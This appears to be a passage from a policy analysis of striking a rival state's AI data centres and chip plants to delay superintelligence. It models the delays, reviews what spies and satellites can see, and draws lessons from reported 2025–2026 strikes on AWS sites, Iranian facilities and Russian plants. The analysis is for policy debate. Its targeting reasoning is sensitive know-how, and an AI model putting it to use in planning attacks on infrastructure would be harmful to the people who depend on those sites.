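According to a Chinese government speech cited by another reader, China had 1,590,000 petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second). This equals about 1.6 million H100s if the government counted 16-bit operations, or about 800,000 if it counted 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast. The higher figure is close to Zakaria's estimate for chips inside China, but the government's total may exclude smuggled chips.

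An attacker would care more about the chips that train new models than about the total. Corvino's estimate of 128,000 H100 equivalents for training is less than 5% of his total, and he divides them among at least twenty organisations. If they were all H100s, they would need somewhat less than 200 megawatts, a small fraction of the power that Epoch tracks worldwide, though less efficient chips would need more. Corvino's figure is probably low by now, because he based it on a training run that DeepSeek disclosed for V3, a model released in 2024. Even if the true number is several times larger, an attacker could know China's total compute quite accurately and still not know where the training chips were.

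The total will soon be out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. In April 2026, it also corrected an accounting error that had inflated its ownership estimates by around a million H100 equivalents, according to its *Changelog*. These figures are useful for rough comparisons between countries, but they were not designed to show how much compute would survive a strike.

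### Chip factories, stocks and substitutes

Chip factories are large and take years to build, and their owners often have shareholders and customers to inform, so an attacker would have little trouble locating the main ones. It would be harder to learn what they produce and what the rival has stockpiled.

In what it calls a conservative estimate, SemiAnalysis puts the capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own factories, so the national total could be higher. The number of AI chips produced depends on how much of this capacity goes to other products, how many finished chips work, and whether there is enough fast memory for them.

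Chip stockpiles are much harder to see than factories because a warehouse full of chips needs no cooling towers or substation. The Institute for Progress reports that Nvidia had made 250,000 H200 chips for China before moving production capacity to a newer design. Zakaria left pending H200 orders out of his total because no one had confirmed them. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so if Chinese buyers received all 250,000, their legal purchases would rise by more than half.

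A hidden stock can matter even if it doesn't close the gap between rivals. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable fast memory as China's entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. But that memory would be very valuable to a Chinese project, and an attacker who counted only the domestic supply would badly underestimate how many chips Huawei could finish.

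The attacker would also have to know what the rival could substitute for lost chips. A developer that loses access to the best chips may keep old ones running longer, buy from another designer or use chips made with a less advanced process. These substitutes are hard to compare. China bought roughly 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. They count as only 224,000 H100 equivalents, but Zakaria considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 for serving users. Manufacturers may also have spare machines and parts in storage, which could help them restart production elsewhere.

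Many of the plants are in countries that have no part in the dispute. This makes some of them easier to study than plants inside a closed rival state, but the attacker would have to know whose chips it was destroying. Chinese firms get many of the same Taiwanese-made chips as American developers through purchase, smuggling and rental. A state that attacked the Taiwanese plants to weaken its rival could cut off part of its own supply.

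Data centres abroad create a similar problem. An attacker who wanted to stop Chinese firms from using rented compute might have to hit American-owned buildings in a third country that also serve other customers. Brookings warns that plans for American AI clusters overseas could put some of the United States' most important strategic assets in a volatile region.

### Confirming that the work has stopped

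After a strike, satellites could show a collapsed roof, wrecked cooling equipment or a building that no longer gave off heat. This would be good evidence that the site had stopped working, but much weaker evidence that the project had stopped. Servers in an undamaged hall might still be usable, and the developers might already have resumed training from a saved copy of the model on rented chips.

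A strike might also leave the attacker knowing less about the project than before, because it could destroy the attacker's best sources. If the attacker had been reading messages on the developer's network, it might lose that access when it destroyed the servers. Surviving staff would probably move to a more secure site and tighten their rules.

Missing a training cluster is less immediately dangerous than missing a nuclear launcher, because a surviving training run cannot destroy a city within the hour. The attacker would have some time to notice the mistake and strike again, depending on how quickly the rival could replace its losses. But a government that had started a war to stop one project would face great pressure to treat any sign of renewed work as proof that the attack had failed.

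### The observability objection and the reply

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that these gaps undermine Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he describes two ways for a state to misjudge its rival. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that China was close to superintelligence, and attack needlessly. Or it might miss a new technique and do nothing until its rival had won.

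Arnold's first reason for expecting such mistakes is that chips, compute and data centres are poor measures of progress. He points to DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American officials and developers in January 2025 because DeepSeek had needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. He also thinks a breakthrough could come faster than spies could report it, and there are too many laboratories and worksites to watch.

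His last concern is the spying itself. A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so the rival may treat the spying as both theft and escalation. Each side would have reason to spread false information that made its own project look less advanced. If each side expected the other to attack as soon as the other detected a breakthrough, each would have reason to attack first.

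In a reply also published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these dangers come from racing towards superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They add that states will fear what they cannot see anyway, so it is better for them to agree on warnings, limits and inspections. This is a fair defence of the proposal, but it doesn't help an attacker know what to hit.

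Their argument about espionage is more relevant to targeting. They describe security at most AI companies as "remarkably lax" and think that well-resourced governments can already get at the companies' information. Intelligence agencies already have reason to try, since spying on rivals' technology is their job. Arnold agrees that American companies have been careless. Lawfare describes a missed chance to tighten security in early 2026, when the Trump administration shelved the US Commerce Department's draft limits on Chinese equipment in American data centres to avoid antagonising Beijing.

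Espionage could reveal what satellite images can't show. One well-placed employee might know which cluster was running the important model, where the copies were and when the developers expected results. The objection is therefore weaker than it would be if states had to rely on satellite images alone. But an employee's information can be wrong or out of date, and a developer that expected an attack could restrict what each employee knew or feed false information to anyone it suspected.

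Analysts also disagree about how much time spies would have. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have an intelligence recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, while David Abecassis, one of their critics, thinks it could take days or weeks. The slower pace would let an agency check one report against another before its government acted, whereas the faster one might force the government to bomb a nuclear-armed state based on a single report.

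Arnold thinks American and allied companies are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, although Chinese companies reveal a lot by publishing their models. American data centres also have more public records. If China fell behind and wanted to stop an American project, it would probably know more about its target than the United States would know about a Chinese one. But it would have many more large sites to deal with, and its knowledge of American data centres would not help it find American submarines.

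## How long destroyed compute would stay destroyed

A strike on a training cluster delays an AI project until its owner replaces the lost chips or finds a way to do without them. If the country was about to add far more compute than it lost, the delay may be only a few months. An attacker that wants a delay of years has to keep new chips from arriving.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A country has 100 units of compute, and its stock grows 2.5-fold a year. It therefore plans to add 150 units in the first year, for a total of 250, and 375 in the second, for a total of 625. New chips arrive evenly through each year.

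If an attacker destroys 90 of a country's 100 units but leaves production alone, the country still adds 150 in the first year. It ends that year with 160, which is 90 short of the 250 it would have had without the attack. In the second year it adds chips at a rate of 375 units a year, so it makes up the difference in 90/375 = 0.24 years and reaches 250 about three months late.

If the attacker also holds each year's additions to a tenth of the plan, the country adds 15 units in the first year, for a total of 25. It adds 37.5 in the second year, for a total of 62.5, and 93.75 in the third, for a total of 156.25. It then needs another 93.75 to reach 250, which takes 0.4 years at the fourth year's rate of about 234 units a year. The country reaches 250 after 3.4 years instead of one, 2.4 years late.

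The attacker could instead cut additions by 90% without damaging the existing stock. The country would then have 115 units after one year, 152.5 after two and about 246 after three, and would reach 250 roughly two years late. That delay is about eight times as long as the one from destroying nearly all of the existing stock.

This advantage disappears if the country already has most of the compute it needs. Suppose its decisive AI system requires 110 units. Without an attack, it would have them in less than a month. The table compares the delays for the two targets.

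| Attack | Delay in reaching 250 units | Delay in reaching 110 units |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy 90 of the 100 units | 3 months | 7 months |
| Cut additions by 90% | 2 years | 7 months |
| Both | 2.4 years | 2.4 years |

In the combined attack, the country always has a tenth of the compute it planned. Its delay in reaching any given amount of compute is therefore the time its stock takes to grow tenfold, which is about two and a half years if the stock grows 2.5-fold a year.

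### How quickly new compute arrives

The growth rate in the example is close to some forecasts of the real one. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year from March 2025, reaching the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips by December 2027. Some developers are growing faster. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI expects its data centre capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI's 2025 capacity would be about 16% of its planned 2027 capacity.

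Growth may not stay this fast. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at 3.4-fold a year historically and about 2.2-fold today, and projects 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because the machines that print the finest circuits on chips are scarce. A country held to a tenth of its planned compute would be 2.9 years behind at today's rate but about ten years behind at the 2031 rate. A single strike would also cause a longer delay. If a country growing 1.25-fold a year lost 90% of its stock, it would reach two and a half times its original stock about 17 months late, instead of three or four months late. But by the time growth had slowed that much, the country would have much more compute and might already have trained the system the attacker feared.

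### A model of strikes on compute

In 2026 a researcher published a model of how far strikes on compute would set back the United States and China. The researcher first chose milestones, including superintelligence, and specified the effective compute (which counts better algorithms as well as chips) needed to train a system that reaches each one.

The model has three main inputs. The first is the growth of the world's compute, taken from AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The second is each country's share of that compute, taken from Epoch AI's lists of clusters and, for China, the estimates in ChinaTalk. These sources give China about 14%, which was lowered to 9% by the date of the attack on the assumption that other countries would have partly closed off its purchases, smuggling and rentals. The third is software progress, taken from another AI Futures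 Project model, in which more compute lets researchers run more experiments and so find better algorithms. Each simulated attack changes the amount of compute available, and the delay is how much later the country reaches the milestone with the attack than without it.

China's true share is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, but this excludes chips they rent. Because the model expresses each attack as a percentage of the country's own compute, an error in China's share would change the date it reached a milestone more than the delay from an attack.

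The author groups the attacks into three scenarios. In the "minimal" one, the attacker hits either the largest data centres or the chip supply. Destroying 50 to 90% of present compute causes very little delay, because new chips soon outnumber the lost ones. Attacking the chip supply produces a peak delay nearly ten times as long. The author thinks that because there are so few leading chip factories and packaging plants, losing them would remove over 90% of new compute for years, even if the makers of memory and chipmaking equipment survived. But this works only if the attacker acts early, because by the time there is clear evidence of very powerful models, the defender already has most of the chips it needs.

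In the "medium" scenario, the attacker hits data centres and the chip supply together. This does not raise the peak delay much, but the attack stays effective for longer (bottom row of the table above) because the factories can no longer replace the chips the defender has lost.

In the "maximal" scenario, the attacker destroys 90% of the defender's compute and most of its chip supply, then continues to destroy 90% of whatever new compute comes online each month. If the factories make a tenth of the planned chips and a tenth of those survive, the defender keeps 1% of its planned additions. In the invented example, the country would then reach 250 units about five years late. This is the most effective attack in the model, but it would require bombing a nuclear-armed state month after month.

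The author suggests treating strikes on compute as a delay of roughly one to five years. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, no scenario produced a delay of more than three years. To cause a delay of years, the attacker would have to destroy several dozen targets, counting both data centres on the rival's mainland and the plants that supply them. One target may contain several separate buildings. That is far fewer targets than Russia or China has nuclear launchers, but far more than the single precise strike that "sabotage" suggests. The author thinks such a campaign against a nuclear power would be enormously difficult to carry out while containing escalation.

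Destroying the other country's data centres would be harder for China than for the United States. China would have more of them to destroy, at a greater distance, and its forces are less able to fight far from home. Attacking the Taiwanese chip plants would also cut China's own supply of Nvidia chips. If the United States responded by destroying Chinese data centres, China might end up further behind than it was before the attack.

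### Rebuilding, pooling chips and improving algorithms

The defender can shorten the delay by rebuilding, but it may struggle to buy more chips than it had already ordered. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that AI company leaders consistently name chip manufacturing capacity as the main limit on their growth. Demand is so strong that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, costs more now than it did several years ago. The worked example accounts for this shortage by assuming that the country never receives more chips than it originally planned. A government could still direct existing orders to its highest priorities.

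The replacement chips would also need buildings and electricity. Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that how soon a new data centre gets power affects its returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do, because permits and grid connections can take a long time. If a damaged site's grid connection survived, its owner could skip part of that wait. If the connection was destroyed too, replacement parts might be hard to find. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) warns that small shortages of copper or the steel used in transformers can delay data centres by years.

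Some replacement parts for American data centres come from China. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that predicts China will slow deliveries of generators, transformers and other parts, particularly if it thinks the United States is close to superintelligence. The report also claims that damage to one critical component could keep a $2 billion data centre offline for six months to a year. Real attacks provide some evidence of repair times, but no one has yet had to rebuild dozens of AI data centres at once.

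A quicker response is to pool the surviving chips. Leading developers use a minority of the world's AI compute, so a government could take chips from other companies and give them to its most important project. The model assumes that the government would give the project nine-tenths of both the surviving compute and all new compute, and that the project would use all of it for AI research and training instead of serving customers.

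Another invented example shows how much this could matter. The leading developer has 20 of a country's 100 units of compute and uses 37% of them to serve customers, the share the model assumes, which leaves 12.6 units for research and training. An attack destroys half of the country's compute, and the government gives the developer 90% of the remaining 50 units. The developer now has 45 units for research and training, more than three times as many as before the attack. The attacker would have to destroy more than 86% of the country's compute to leave the developer with less for research and training than it had before.

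In the model, pooling compute in the month of the attack almost cancels the delay from a medium strike. After an attack on the chip supply alone, pooling can leave the leading project with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. The author warns that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could therefore backfire if it frightened the US government into giving one company most of the country's chips.

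Pooling would be harder in practice because the surviving chips would be of different designs and spread across many sites, often too far apart to work as one cluster. They could run thousands of separate experiments but would be less suited to one very large training run, especially since an attacker would have hit the biggest clusters first. Businesses that relied on AI services would lose them. The defender could pool its chips only once, so it would not have the same reserve after a second attack.

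It is also unclear what to count as the attack's effect. The author thinks the fears that would lead a state to bomb its rival's compute would also lead the rival to centralise it. A rival that had already done so would reach superintelligence sooner, but an attack would set it back by the full amount because it would have no other companies' chips left to take.

Better algorithms would also offset some of the loss. In the first worked example, the combined attack put the country about two and a half years behind. If algorithms also became twice as efficient each year, its effective compute would grow fivefold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and it would be only about 1.4 years behind. But researchers need chips to test new ideas, so the attack would slow progress on algorithms too. If efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year after the attack, the country would reach the level it had planned for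 the end of the first year about two years late.

These results are close to a rule of thumb in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. The rule is only weak support because it is a rough estimate of the American lead over China, and neither country has lost its data centres in a war.

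### Striking early or waiting for evidence

An attack on the chip supply delays a rival most when the rival has yet to buy most of its chips. An early attack would also require fewer strikes, because the rival would have fewer data centres. But at that stage the rival's AI systems may be unimpressive, and few governments would start a war over what they might become. If the attacker waits for stronger evidence, the rival will have installed more of the chips it needs.

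Sabotage is easier to justify if there is a recognisable point at which a project is clearly dangerous but can still be stopped. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies the existence of such a point as a key assumption behind proposals to attack dangerous AI projects. Outsiders would have to be able to see the project reach that point, and stopping it there would have to prevent the development of smarter-than-human AI. There may be no such point if progress is gradual or depends on a change in algorithms that outsiders can't see.

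Forecasts are a poor substitute for that signal. Within three months of publishing its model, the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its researchers, had moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A government that had timed an attack by the earlier forecast would have been more than a year late by the revised one, and a year is a large part of the delay it could hope to achieve.

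A late attacker can recover some of the lost delay by making the attack bigger. In the invented example, cutting production would delay the 110-unit target by only seven months, but destroying the existing chips as well would delay it by 2.4 years. One disadvantage of waiting is therefore greater escalation. An early attacker might be able to cut off the chip supply without striking its rival's territory, while a late attacker would have to bomb data centres there.

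Hendrycks and colleagues want states to start with espionage and cyberattacks, which require less certainty than an air campaign. A government might reasonably begin those early and keep missiles for an emergency. But if the model is right, missiles used that late would gain the attacker at most three years, and only if it hit many more targets than it would have needed to at the start.

The value of the delay also depends on how each side uses it. The author expects the defender to move its project into hardened sites under military control and to concentrate on AI that could defeat the attacker. An attacker that wanted more time for AI safety research might find its rival less willing to share such research or slow down voluntarily.

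### How far to trust the estimates

In the model, the defender keeps racing and pays whatever it costs to keep to its construction plan, so the estimated delay may be too short. The author expects real attacks to frighten off investors and insurers, and leaves open whether the government would replace their money. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that even an ordinary one-year delay in starting would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. Private companies would be unlikely to keep building gigawatt campuses that might be bombed unless a government took on most of the risk.

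The model counts only chips, but an attack might also kill engineers, persuade others to leave, or destroy records that the developer had not copied elsewhere. Those losses would lengthen the delay. The model also measures compute as a percentage, which assumes that any surviving chip could do the work of any lost one. If the surviving chips were too scattered for a large training run, the actual delay would be longer than the model estimates.

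Fast software progress also shortens the modelled delay, and it is the least certain assumption. The three-year limit depends on AI systems increasingly doing AI research, so that algorithms keep improving quickly even when chips are scarce. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers a very different picture. It concerns the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. In the forecast, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute:

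future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

By this formula, progress would stop if compute stopped growing. Suppose the time horizon was doubling every four months and an attack halved the growth rate of compute. Each doubling would then take eight months, so four doublings would finish 16 months late and eight would finish 32 months late. An attack that permanently slowed growth would therefore delay distant milestones more than near ones. After a single strike that did not damage production, the defender would gradually catch up with its original plan.

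The formula follows from a theoretical result, but the forecast takes its past growth rates from data on one company, OpenAI, and covers slower spending, not an attack. A country under attack might work much harder on algorithms than a company with a smaller budget. Still, no one has observed AI systems improving algorithms quickly after losing most of their compute, so the faster progress in the strike model is also an extrapolation.

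Other assumptions make the modelled delay too long. The model takes the percentage destroyed as given, although real missiles miss and attackers overlook sites. A defender might have finished chips in storage, or restart damaged plants sooner than the author expects. The decisive system might also need less compute than the author's target, in which case the surviving chips could be enough and the attack might cause no delay.

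By contrast, the omissions concerning money, staff and scattered chips all make the estimate too short, possibly by a lot. Three years is therefore a better estimate of the delay for a determined, well-funded defender with fast-improving software than of the longest delay an attack could cause. A defender whose investors and engineers left could lose more time.

Stopping the rival for good would take much more. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers it implausible that deterrence would permanently halt AI progress, partly because some sources of progress do not depend on large clusters in particular places. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), however, suggests that a moratorium on making AI chips might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing compute or algorithms. But that proposal covers every country and assumes that the computers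 needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet. To get a similar delay by bombing chip factories, an attacker would have to act before those computers existed and then keep its rival from rebuilding the factories for decades.

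## What strikes on data centres, chip plants and nuclear bases have shown

Recent wars offer a rough check on these estimates. Iran has hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, and the United States and Israel have reportedly hit data centres in Tehran. Ukraine has attacked Russian chip plants and the bases of Russia's nuclear bombers. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's uranium enrichment sites. None of these targets was a large training cluster, and only the Ukrainian attacks hit the territory of a nuclear-armed state.

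### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

In early March 2026, days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones directly hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Another drone landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra* quotes a company statement of 3 March that lists structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

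The drones may have destroyed few servers. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a Czech news article, describes an internal AWS document that Business Insider obtained. At one site that took a direct hit, the attack knocked out 14 racks of servers and affected five more. The site also had serious structural damage, water got in, and the cooling failed. If racks of AI chips draw about 100 kilowatts each, a gigawatt campus could hold up to 10,000 of them, and losing 19 racks would mean losing about 0.2%. The owner might still have to shut down whole halls until it restored power and cooling, but it could move the surviving chips elsewhere. The document covers one building soon after the attack, so it is a weak guide to Amazon's total losses.

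Repairs have taken far longer than Amazon first suggested. In March, AWS said recovery could take at least a day, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*. At the end of April, it expected to need several more months. In mid-September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) described the sites in both countries as still offline. In late October, The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that Amazon had struggled to repair them. By then almost eight months had passed, within the six months to a year that TIME reported for damage to one critical component.

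Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that on 15 September AWS gave up on all data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE availability zones. Each AWS region has at least three of these zones, and each zone has one or more data centres that are physically separate from those in the others. The company was still working on the other two UAE zones, and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. *İran, BAE ve Bahreyn'deki Amazon merkezini vurmuştu*, from the Iranian news agency ABNA, cites a Wall Street Journal count that AWS had restored only five of more than 130 services in the UAE and five of more than 140 in Bahrain. The count covers products such as storage or databases, so it doesn't show how much of the hardware still works.

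The zones in a region are all within 100 kilometres of one another, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). This spacing protects customers from a fire or a flood, but not from an enemy that can reach the whole area. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that AWS acknowledged the damage exceeded what its services were designed to survive. Customers with copies outside the region did much better. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully working again. A distant copy would save an AI developer's model in the same way.

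Eight months is not a reliable measure of how long repairs take, because Iran kept attacking. A second zone in Bahrain went down in April, which took the whole region offline, and Iran hit the Bahrain site again on 21 July. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also made it slower and more expensive to bring in heavy electrical and cooling equipment. Amazon had little reason to hurry, because most of its customers had moved and any new servers would have been exposed to more drone attacks. A government rebuilding its most important AI project would try much harder, although its enemy would also have more reason to strike again.

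Amazon could afford the loss. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and AWS has 39 regions around the world. The damaged sites also served general business customers. The few campuses that train a country's most advanced models would be much harder to replace after an attack.

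### Why Iran struck and how others responded

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) gave two reasons for its July strike on an Amazon data centre in Bahrain. One was Amazon's support for the American military. Goldman (2026), in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, cites an IRGC post about the company's cloud services for US military intelligence. The other, reported by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), was retaliation for American strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant. Both may be true. If so, Iran attacked a data centre in retaliation for strikes on a target that had nothing to do with AI.

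Iran attacked an American company's data centres without provoking the United States to use nuclear weapons. But the data centres were in the UAE and Bahrain, which have no nuclear weapons, and the United States was already bombing Iran. Goldman describes an American attack on an Iranian data centre as a response to Iran's strikes, but it is impossible to tell how much else Washington did in response and how much it would have done anyway. The case is better evidence about the damage from such strikes than about how the United States would react to losing a training cluster in Texas.

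Investors have mostly stayed in the Gulf. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects there has generally continued, despite delays and a sharp rise in insurance costs. ABNA had claimed that OpenAI's five-gigawatt project in Abu Dhabi was completely suspended. The continued work counts somewhat against the expectation that an attack would scare off private investors, but rich Gulf governments are backing these projects, and Iran has not yet destroyed one of them. The Speaker of Iran's parliament has renewed the threat by announcing a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish countries that help AI companies involved in military action against Iran.

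The attacks are also making future targets harder to find and hit. The UAE is considering a new plan for its five-gigawatt campus that would spread the data centres across the country. An Oracle executive told The National that the company is reluctant to reveal the locations of all its data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia because it doesn't want "bad actors" to work them out. Analysts who count AI data centres rely heavily on company announcements, so they will probably learn less about the Gulf. Oracle's customers are asking about "digital embassies", which would let them move a service to another country while keeping it under their own country's legal control.

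### Data centres in Tehran

Much less is known about US and Israeli strikes on data centres in Iran. *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, relays a Bloomberg report from March 2026 that the two countries had attacked data centres in Tehran linked to the IRGC. The article gives no details of the damage.

On 5 April, a strike hit the data centre of Sharif University of Technology, a leading Iranian university, according to Anews' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026), which relies on Iran's Fars News Agency. The data centre supported Iran's national AI platform and thousands of other digital services. Shafaqna's *Sharif University damaged in US-Israeli attacks on Iran* adds that Iranian officials said in late 2024 that the platform now included all the country's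 AI projects. Iran's first vice president said that Iranian knowledge was not held in its buildings, and that the attackers had used bunker-buster bombs.

This appears to be the closest case to a strike on a rival's AI programme, because the target was a government's central AI facility on its own territory. But all the details come from Iranian sources, which had reason to emphasise that the target was a university, and those details don't show that the attackers chose the building because of its AI work. Neither account includes an estimate of how many chips the strike destroyed or how long the platform was down. Iran also has no nuclear weapons, and the strike came five weeks into a war that had already killed its supreme leader, so its reaction cannot show how a nuclear-armed government would respond to losing its main AI facility.

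### Russian chip plants

Ukraine's campaign against Russian chip plants gives better evidence about a nuclear-armed state. Kremniy El in Bryansk employs about 1,700 people and sells nearly everything it makes to the Russian Defence Ministry, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Missiles Strike Major Microchip Factory in Bryansk* (2026). The table lists the best-known attacks on Kremniy El and two other plants.

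| Date | Plant | Weapons | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Kremniy El, Bryansk | Drones | Damage unclear |
| January 2025 | Kremniy El, Bryansk | Drones | Company announced that it had suspended production |
| May and July 2025 | Mikron, Zelenograd | Drones | Little effect |
| 10 March 2026 | Kremniy El, Bryansk | Cruise missiles, drones | One department destroyed, according to a Ukrainian analyst |
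| June 2026 | VZPP-Mikron, Voronezh | Cruise missiles | Several hits, damage unclear |
| 7 July 2026 | Kremniy El, Bryansk | Not specified | Ukraine still assessing the damage |

The March attack seems to have done the most damage. UNN's *In Russia, the "Kremniy El Group" plant, which produces chips* reports that the missiles were probably Storm Shadows, which Britain and France developed. Serhiy Kuzan, the analyst in the table, heads a Ukrainian security think tank. He says in Dagens' *Ukrainian strike hits Russian chip plant tied to missile production* that Ukraine had already hit the plant six or seven times, mostly with drones, and that the missiles did much more damage.

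Even modest damage can stop a chip plant because dust ruins chips. Soha's *Nhà sản xuất vi điện tử lớn nhất của Nga*, a Vietnamese article, says that Kremniy El's most advanced parts need air with no more than one dust particle per litre. A hole in the wall could halt production even if every machine survived. The article also says that seven Storm Shadow missiles hit the plant and that the plant can be regarded as destroyed.

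Later events make that doubtful. UNN's *After the strike on "Kremniy El" in Bryansk* cites Atesh, a pro-Ukrainian partisan movement, whose agents reported damage near the workshops and urgent efforts to resume production. Atesh has an interest in keeping the plant on Ukraine's target list. But Ukraine struck the plant again four months later, according to a statement by its General Staff reported in Алексєєв's *Сили оборони вдарили по підприємствах ВПК РФ у Брянській області* (2026). It would have had little reason to if the plant had been beyond repair.

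None of these reports gives a restart date. Kremniy El had presumably resumed work by March 2026, so the January 2025 stoppage lasted less than 14 months and may have lasted only days. The July attack doesn't prove that the plant was producing again, since Ukraine may have wanted to interrupt repairs. The evidence on recovery supports only the conclusion that Ukraine had to attack the plant repeatedly.

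Air defences can also stop missiles from reaching a plant. Mikron, on the outskirts of Moscow, is the only Russian plant that can make chips with 90-nanometre features, and about 130 air-defence positions surround the capital. The chief designer of the Ukrainian arms company Fire Point estimated that each of its planned FP-9 ballistic missiles would have about a 25% chance of getting through. At that rate, Ukraine would have to fire eight for a 90% chance of at least one hit, and one hit might not stop production.

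The plant in Voronezh was less well protected. Левакин (2026) says in *Полупроводники, микросхемы и не только* that several cruise missiles hit it. Радіо Свобода's *У Воронежі зазнав ракетної атаки завод напівпровідників* attributes its report of the attack to channels that monitor the war.

UNN says that Kremniy El makes components for Russia's Topol-M and Bulava missiles, which carry nuclear warheads. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, therefore used European missiles to hit a supplier of Russia's nuclear forces inside Russia, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This suggests that an attack on a chip plant need not lead to nuclear war, even if the plant matters to the nuclear arsenal.

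Kremniy El is still only a loose parallel for AI infrastructure. Its products include diodes, transistors and power modules, which are much simpler than AI chips, and Russia can get some electronics from abroad through unofficial channels. Losing the plant would slow the production of new missiles, but it would not disable any that Russia already has or put Russia years behind in a contest it thinks will decide its future. With a plant that makes leading AI chips, the owner's government would have more to lose, and the plant would probably take longer to rebuild because few companies can supply its machines.

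### Russian bomber bases

Ukraine came much closer to conventional counterforce on 1 June 2025, when it attacked bases that house Russia's long-range bombers. For the operation, called Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service had hidden 117 small drones in trucks and driven them across Russia, after about a year and a half of preparation. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

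Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, including about a third of the bombers that carry Russia's cruise missiles. American officials told Reuters a few days later that up to 20 aircraft had been hit and about 10 destroyed. Analysts who studied satellite images and Ukraine's footage confirmed that roughly a dozen were destroyed or badly damaged, mostly Tu-95MS and Tu-22M3 bombers. Russia's Defence Ministry admitted only that several aircraft had caught fire. Ukraine claimed to have hit about four times as many aircraft as American officials thought it had destroyed, even though the aircraft stood in the open and anyone could buy images of them afterwards.

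The results varied from base to base, even though the attacks shared a plan and a type of drone. Nearly all the confirmed losses were at Belaya and at Olenya in the Arctic. The attacks on two bases closer to Moscow did little visible damage to bombers, and a truck meant for a fifth base, in the Far East, caught fire before it could release its drones.

Russia can't easily replace the lost aircraft, because it no longer builds either type. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it still had about 60 long-range bombers in January 2026, not counting the medium-range Tu-22M3. The attack left Russia's silos, mobile launchers and submarines untouched. Satellite images later showed that Russia had moved bombers to more distant bases, so a second, similar attack would be harder.

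Vladimir Putin told President Trump that he would have to respond, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons. On the night of 5 June, it fired more than 400 drones and 40 missiles at Ukraine, and called this an answer to Ukrainian "terrorist acts". Russia had been bombarding Ukrainian cities for three years, so it's hard to know how much of the attack was a response.

Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers is the best available evidence that a state can destroy part of a nuclear arsenal by conventional means without being attacked with nuclear weapons. Several things may explain why Russia tolerated it. The bombers had been firing conventional missiles at Ukraine, so Moscow could see why Ukraine wanted them destroyed. Ukraine had been attacking bomber bases since December 2022, which gave the Russian leadership time to get used to such losses. Ukraine also had no prospect of destroying the rest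 of the arsenal. If the United States had carried out the same attack while bombing Russian data centres, Russia would have had to consider that its silos might be next.

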